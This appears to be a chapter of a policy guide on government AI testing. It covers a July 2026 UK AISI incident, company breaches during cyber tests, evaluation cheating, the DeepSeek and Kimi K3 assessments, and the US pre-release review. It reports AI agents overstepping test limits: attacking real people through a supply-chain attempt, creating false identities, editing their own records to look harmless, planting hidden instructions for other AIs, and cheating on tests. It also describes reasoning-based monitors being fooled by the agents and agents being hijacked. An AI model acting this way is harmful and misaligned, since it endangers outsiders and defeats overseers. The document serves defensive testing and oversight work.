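An institute has to provide its own containment when it tests a model with the safeguards switched off. In July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests used their internet access to target real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers had given the agents this access on purpose, so the agents had not escaped.

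### Four days in July

The test compared an existing cyber range, or simulated network, with a new one. Testers did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges, and gave each agent a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Virtual machines separated the agents from UK AISI's other systems. The agents could use the open internet to download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. UK AISI says both choices had been common practice in tests of frontier models.

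Most runs went as intended, but in ten of them staff later found 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's long attempt at a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people rely on. The agent proposed a change to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems.

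A human maintainer caught the malicious code and rejected it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Wiping the sandbox between runs doesn't remove what an agent has left on the internet. Because some runs influenced others, the table's nine runs out of 43 (21%) are a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 goes out of bounds.

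The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the tests.

UK AISI notified GitHub, the website where the agent had proposed its code. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms and helped remove what the agent had left behind. The institute also contacted other affected people and said it planned to have METR review the incident independently. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

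The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise powerful products, since UK AISI published its own mistakes and GitHub confirmed part of the story. Some commentators had wondered this about such incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is much less certain what the agent understood about its targets.

### Why the agents went out of bounds

UK AISI thinks the agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the limits of the test. But agents with the correct instructions sometimes exceeded those limits too. The institute also hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

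OpenAI seems to describe the instructions differently. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian article that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its agent's two actions were going online in ways the main prompt had forbidden. Both accounts could be right if the prompt restricted how agents connected but not what they did once online. A company can avoid this kind of dispute by asking for the exact prompt before the test.

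On 23 October, UK AISI published experiments on Mythos 5's behaviour. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack was harmful and then go ahead. In its written reasoning, it justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. UK AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue the task.

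Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started from a run that was already going wrong, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run would end in an attack. The gap between the models suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour, but UK AISI also saw other models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

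### Breaches in the companies' own tests

Two days after UK AISI stopped its test, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during its cyber tests. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

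OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. The Insider reports that a configuration error by the contractor, Irregular, had connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. Kumari also lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak testing environments and access controls. According to The Indian Express, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents.

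| | UK AISI's test | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental |
| Instructions | No specific ban on deceiving people | "No internet access", but no list of permitted targets |
| Who built the test | UK AISI | An outside partner |
| How testers found out | Security alert during the test | Search of old transcripts |
| Effect on outsiders | No harm found | Break-ins to real systems |
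| Independent review | METR, with the scope undecided in August | METR, for eight weeks or longer |

In each case, each party's duties depended on what it controlled. UK AISI controlled the network, the prompts and the monitoring, so it had to restrict the agents, tell them their limits, watch them and stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the institute switch off their filters, so they had to warn it of anything they knew about how the models behaved without those filters. Anthropic may have had little to pass on, because its own pre-release checks had not revealed problems this severe.

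In Anthropic's tests, the partner had to deliver an environment as isolated as the prompt claimed. But Anthropic regularly used these tests on models with their safeguards off, so it also had a duty to check the isolation and read the records afterwards. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Legal liability is a separate question, and a court would want to see the contracts to decide it.

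### Conditions to settle before a joint test

In August, UK AISI promised three changes. It would put detailed network controls on its cyber ranges, as it already did in its other tests, and require testers to justify internet access. It would add live monitoring that can flag or block actions. It would also check more carefully that tasks are solvable in the intended way. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A company should therefore ask which protections will be working on the day of its test.

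These changes followed an accident rather than the prospect of a new law, so they are poor evidence for pre-compliance, but they are still a good basis for a contract. If the company with the cyber-defence exercises now wants the institute to test its model's attacking skills with the filters off, the two sides have to settle five conditions.

*Network access.* The sandbox should have no network connection by default. If the agent needs software, testers can put approved copies inside the sandbox. If it needs a real website, the agreement should name the site and give the reason. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside address, and the run should start only if the script can't connect. This simple check would probably have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests.

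The prompt should also list the permitted targets and forbid contact with anyone else. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 ignored plain statements that its target was a real person, so the network controls have to work even when the model ignores the prompt.

A model tested on a closed network may look weaker than it is, because real attackers can use the internet. Testers can recover some realism by building imitation websites. They should also remove real names and passwords from the sandbox. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that a sandboxed agent had identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

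*Monitoring.* The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, too long for one person to watch. An automatic monitor should block forbidden actions and alert someone on duty, including at night. It should judge what the agent does and give little weight to the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning, and they missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its new live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for.

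The person on duty at either organisation should be able to stop the test without asking a manager. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can cut off access while the institute isolates its own machines. Neither side should delete anything, because investigators will need the transcripts. They should also pause related tests, as UK AISI did, until they know whether other agents have done the same thing.

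The company and the institute might agree to tell each other about an incident within an hour and to contact affected outsiders as soon as they identify them. The agreement should name the person responsible for contacting outsiders, so that a software maintainer isn't left waiting while the two organisations discuss whose job it is. A public account can follow within a week or so if it is labelled preliminary. Anthropic, for example, first said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

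The contract's liability clause can divide costs between the company and the institute, but it can't give either permission to break into someone else's computer. A reasonable starting point is that whoever controls the network pays for damage caused through an open connection, while the company would pay if it supplied the wrong model or concealed a known problem. A small company should check whether its insurance covers damage its model does in someone else's test, and get legal advice on whether a public body can accept the clause.

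### When a score is misleading

If the maintainer had approved the malicious code and the agent had used it to reach the protected data, a scorer that checked only the final answer would have recorded a pass, as it would for an honest solution. An agent that tried to deceive a real person and failed could get the same zero as one that gave up after ten minutes.

Less dramatic versions of this problem are common. Four days before the incident began, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. It counts out-of-scope actions as cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. The Decoder gives these rates from the study:

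| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The first figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a standard error of at least 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. The rates also don't measure how serious the cheating was. Mythos Preview cheated least often of the five, yet the later Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in July.

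Cheating can change a company's results a lot. In the earlier example, a model passed 80 of 200 runs of the cyber-defence exercises, or 40%. Suppose staff discover that in 20 of those passes the model had opened an answer key left on the server by mistake. If they count these runs as failures, the score falls to 30%. If they leave the runs out, it is 60 out of 180, or 33%. Neither figure measures how often the model would have passed without the key, so the company should remove the key and run the affected exercises again.

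A faulty test can also make a model look less capable than it is. If an exercise has no solution, every run counts as a failure.

Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough. UK AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Someone has to examine the transcripts to see what the models did, but each one can be dozens of pages long, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. At 30 pages each, the company's 200 transcripts would fill 6,000 pages.

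UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a way to analyze transcripts with Scout, a free companion to Inspect. A scan can search for certain words or addresses, or it can have a language model answer a question about every transcript. The question should be specific. "Did the agent open a file outside the folders named in its instructions?" will get more consistent answers than "Did the agent cheat?"

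People then have to check the scanner. Suppose it flags 30 of the 200 runs, and staff agree that 20 of those 30 involved cheating. They should also read a random sample of the other 170. If they read 40 and find one more case, the scanner has probably missed about four in total, though with a sample this small the true number could easily be several times higher. The company could then improve the question and scan again.

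Transect, a newer free tool, helps reviewers follow an agent's work, find the parts that need close attention and check an interpretation against the transcript, according to UK AISI. CAISI, the American centre, has used AI tools for similar work. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff used them to find and fix cheating in their own tests.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude might have had internet access, but missed the fourth break-in because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. After its own incident, UK AISI also began checking its past tests for similar behaviour. A smaller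 company can make such a search much easier by keeping a list of every test it runs, with the network settings and the location of the transcripts.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

On 28 September, UK AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attempt supply-chain attacks in a simulation. In the test, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI says that in its own alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be correct, because a model could break fewer rules across a wide range of tasks and still be more prone to one serious kind of attack. A customer who plans to let an agent edit shared software should give more weight to the British result, while one who wants an agent to sort invoices might care more about the average.

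Results from a simulation may not predict what a model would do to real people. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had. Both models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so testers couldn't tell whether they would have held back from a real target.

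A good result would be just as hard to interpret. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A company could still run a simulation like UK AISI's before a joint test. If the model attacks simulated outsiders, the institute will know to expect problems in the joint test, but a run without attacks would not justify opening the network.

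## How institutes deal with companies below the frontier: DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and ElevenLabs

The joint tests of Claude, o1 and GPT-5.5 depended on the developers' cooperation, but an institute can test a public model without it. If the developer has published the weights, staff can download them and run the model on their own servers. If the developer only sells access, staff can open a customer account, though the developer's filters will then be on.

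The results can affect a company that never agreed to be tested. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and cited them in arguing that the United States should "go on offense" against China's AI developers.

### How CAISI tests a model it has downloaded

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of the method. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's cloud servers. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings and used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check the set-up, they reproduced two scores Z.ai had reported. They used a prompt from Z.ai on mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

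A developer can therefore influence a test it takes no part in by publishing clear settings, prompts and scores, which make an institute less likely to run its model badly. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber attack, safeguards or agent security, so CAISI had no developer figures to check its own against in those areas.

CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect's built-in agent and published the limits it used, such as 300 messages per task in one cyber benchmark. A company that already uses Inspect can run the public tests under the same limits before it releases a model's weights.

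CAISI measured the capabilities of the American models with their outer filters off, which only their developers could arrange. GLM-5.2 has no such filters when someone runs it privately. CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place. In a separate safeguard test, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks as an agent.

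### DeepSeek in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported results for three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST mentions no contribution from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the company's interface.

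| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, cyber tasks solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems solved | 55% | 63–67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked agent tried to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |

The last row comes from tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. R1-0528 was, on average across all these tests, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents also sent phishing emails and ran malware.

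CAISI also measured cost and censorship. GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results for 35% less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST reported that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

### Was the DeepSeek report fair?

Hartford called the report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes models without refusals, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his points are good. He objected that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. If so, the weakness would come from how developers build open models and have little to do with China.

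CAISI included one open American model, gpt-oss. But NIST's summary pools the American models' jailbreaking results, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did on its own, and one model wouldn't be enough to settle the question.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week. Such gaps are hard to avoid when testing takes weeks and developers release models every few months. A company in DeepSeek's position can run the public benchmarks CAISI used on its new model and publish the comparison.

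The political framing came mostly from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". CAISI's staff were more careful, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags* quotes them warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and saying that including a model did not mean endorsing it.

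Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights locally, which sends nothing. He is right about the data, but an agent running on any server can still be hijacked and made to email passwords to a criminal. Hartford himself tells developers to test any model for jailbreaks before building a product on it.

The most technical criticism concerned elicitation. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores were close to DeepSeek's own on three knowledge benchmarks but much lower on SWE-bench Verified. They blamed the agent software CAISI had used and concluded that the report understated DeepSeek's performance on an important benchmark.

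CAISI (2026) dealt with part of this in its next major DeepSeek test, which evaluated V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks in advance, reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, and gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. It also acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and budgets. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

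CAISI reached that figure by treating models like students taking an exam. In its formula, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

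In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) replied that three of V4's nine benchmarks explained the large gap in points. CAISI ran only part of the first, a cyber benchmark, and estimated the rest. The second, PortBench, is private. CAISI scored the third, a set of abstract puzzles, differently from the public ranking. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, so these three benchmarks would account for about half of V4's result. Brand and Lambert noted that an index from Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at three to seven months. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does.

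Private benchmarks are hard to judge from outside. V4 was seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 34 behind on the private PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, or PortBench may be harder. CAISI could narrow the disagreement by letting another institute run PortBench in confidence.

### Kimi K3: a test before the weights came out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They don't disclose who hosted it or whether Moonshot took part.

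One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for every stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

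Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a different score on the same benchmark, 21.4%. The institutes don't explain the difference, which is about a third the size of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven. The network has no defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems once someone had given it a way in.

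The institutes switched off the American models' filters for these tests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores compare ability fairly, but they understate how useful K3 could be to an ordinary criminal, who can't switch off the American models' filters. Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other companies can now run the model themselves.

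### What a lag of four to seven months means

UK AISI estimates an open-weight model's lag by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and also attempted longer attacks, including The Last Ones. The table shows these results alongside CAISI's.

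| Model and test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| V4 Pro, UK AISI short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro, UK AISI range | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
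| V4 Pro, CAISI all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber ability. But V4 Pro's result on the range falls outside UK AISI's headline gap of four to seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model for cyber work even then. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single figure doesn't show which abilities the open models have.

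Price matters as well as ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

A company just behind the frontier can treat the institutes' tests of the leading models as an early warning about its own models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. If the lag held, open models would reach the same level between August and November. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag can't predict this, but a company could still use those months to prepare its tests.

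On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's ability, so it is poor evidence that companies test because they expect legal duties. Two weeks is half the testing time that Europe's code of practice treats as appropriate.

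A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. The American pre-release review reportedly leaves out open models, so the developer's own tests may be the last check before release.

### Voice security and chemistry questions

A company that doesn't train frontier models can still work with an institute if it has expertise or a product in one risky area. ElevenLabs makes software that generates and copies human voices. On 18 February 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with the company to explore the "security and societal implications of voice AI systems". That description doesn't establish whether UK AISI tests ElevenLabs' products before release.

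Voice cloning fits UK AISI's work on fraud because a criminal with a copied voice can pose as a customer's daughter or a company's finance director. A voice company could give an institute an early version of its product and recordings from volunteers, and ask testers to copy the voices without proof of permission. The company could then count how many attempts succeed and how many listeners believe the copies are real. It could also check whether its voice assistant discloses that it is an AI. In June 2026, UK AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests for this disclosure in speech and text across five languages.

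Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers and governments, contributed a benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark, DualChem, as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale proposed working on national security, and the government chose chemistry.

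Scale ran DualChem on about 30 frontier models. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when the models identified an answer as open to misuse, they usually gave it. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find this.

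DualChem gives the government a test that developers haven't been able to train on, because Scale keeps the questions private. A company that wants a score would presumably have to ask Scale or the American centre to run the test. The results don't measure how much a novice could make with a model's help, which would take an uplift study.

The partnership began in February 2025 and produced its first benchmark only after the centre was renamed in autumn 2026, so a smaller company shouldn't expect quick results from a similar agreement. Scale also has a commercial motive. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build more such tests in any subject the government cares about. Scale's work therefore adds little support to the pre-compliance claim.

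### Which subjects to test in depth

Few companies can afford expert red-teaming in every subject, and the institutes don't attempt it either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities with long agent tasks but covered dangerous biology with a set of questions. It graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gives wrong answers would therefore look more dangerous than it is, but for a first screen, overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it.

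Suppose the company with the cyber-defence exercises is about to publish its model's weights. It could apply the Frontier Model Forum's comparison method to each subject, with the strongest model whose weights are already public as the baseline. If its own model is clearly weaker, an attacker gains little by switching to it. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Subject | Cheap screen | Result against the public model | Next step |
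|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Short tasks, three runs each | About equal | Cyber range, expert red-teaming, approach an institute |
| Biology | 300 unpublished questions | Weaker overall, equal on laboratory problems | Experts review those answers and write harder questions |
| Chemistry | 300 unpublished questions | Much weaker | Stop until the next major update |
| Voice fraud | None | The model produces no speech | None |

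If every developer releases a model slightly stronger than the last public one, each release looks harmless in this comparison, even though public models become steadily more dangerous. The company should therefore also set a fixed limit. For example, it might fully test any model that completes a whole simulated attack, whatever rival models can do.

Cheap screens can also miss rare successes. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, three runs would all fail 73% of the time. Recording how many steps the model completes helps. K3 averaged 17 steps, which would have suggested that it needed a longer test. Ten runs on a similar range would cost about $460 at GLM-5.2's prices, so for many companies the experts' time would be the main expense.

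The testing a company needs to do before release also depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can start with light tests, watch for misuse and tighten access later. If it publishes the weights, it should investigate borderline results beforehand and assume that users will remove the model's refusals. Instead of relying on refusals, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI found that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. The company should therefore train a copy of its model on the omitted material and repeat the tests before release.

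## The American pre-release review under the June 2026 executive order

CAISI could test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without anyone's permission because the developers had published the weights. It needs an American company's agreement to test that company's model before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered security agencies to set up a second kind of pre-release review, which focuses on cyber attack. Both kinds are officially voluntary, but critics say the government has, in effect, begun to license AI models.

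### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST says the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to match Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan.

The agreements cover testing before release, including in classified settings and on versions with reduced safeguards. They also let CAISI retest a model after release and do research with the developer. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. A company that signs with CAISI should therefore ask which other agencies will handle its model.

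NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret because it appears to combine tests before and after release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration also did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose because of the results.

White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they finished the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

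### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. Even this role for Commerce was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the order with a draft from May.

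The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public won't get to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

Their second job was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

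- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens. CAISI could still test that model under an agreement.

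Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Many news reports instead describe them as coming before public release.

Officials fought mainly over the length of the window. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, secured the 30-day limit while others were pushing for compulsory testing, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

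Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits only the new review, not the government's other legal powers, such as export controls. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a company that wants a firm end date or protection for its trade secrets needs to put them in its own agreement.

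Another section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. Ropes & Gray suggests that companies check whether their agents' behaviour could count as exceeding authorised access. Developers have good reason to check their test agents too, because agents under test attacked real organisations in the July incidents.

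### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said the framework was finished on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration presented it to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

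Most of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from unnamed officials and companies:

| Subject | The order's text | What journalists reported about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Officials give the criteria only to developers and researchers who need them |
| How the government tests | A classified benchmark | The framework should mirror tests already under way |
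| How long it has access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Who may take part | Developers that choose to | Officials are working with many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

The expectation about existing tests comes from Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The reports on access to the criteria and the wider group of companies come from tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays Axios's reporting. The tportal article also quotes an official saying that the White House won't necessarily publish something just because it isn't classified.

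The accounts seem to conflict. The Croatian article says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor reported that they had not seen the details before the meeting. Both could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text. Forlini also wasn't sure that the version companies discussed on 4 August was final.

The review reportedly leaves out open models, although the order contains no such exemption. A developer that plans to publish its weights should get written confirmation of whether its model is exempt. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme they hadn't read. Many companies near the frontier are probably in that position.

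### A release calendar

Suppose the company with the cyber-defence exercises decides to sell access to its next model instead of publishing the weights, and opts into the review. It could plan backwards from its public launch:

| Days before launch | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Start negotiating confidentiality, security and reporting terms | A guess, allowing 15 days |
| 65 | Ask whether the model is covered, and supply it for the benchmark | A guess, because the order sets no deadline for the answer |
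| 44 | If it is covered, give the government access | The order's maximum of 30 days |
| 14 | Release it to trusted partners | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview |
| 0 | Release it to the public | |

A review with a 30-day limit could therefore take 65 days, or 80 including the negotiations. The government may finish in under 30 days, but a slow decision on whether the model is covered could easily use up the time saved.

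The company should ask for initial findings by day 24, which would leave ten days to fix problems and have testers check the fixes before the partners get the model. It should also give the government the version it plans to sell, or explain how the two versions differ, because a final round of training could change the model's cyber abilities. UK AISI could test the same version during this period, but the request to delay British access to Claude Mythos 5.1 is a reason to first ask American officials whether they object.

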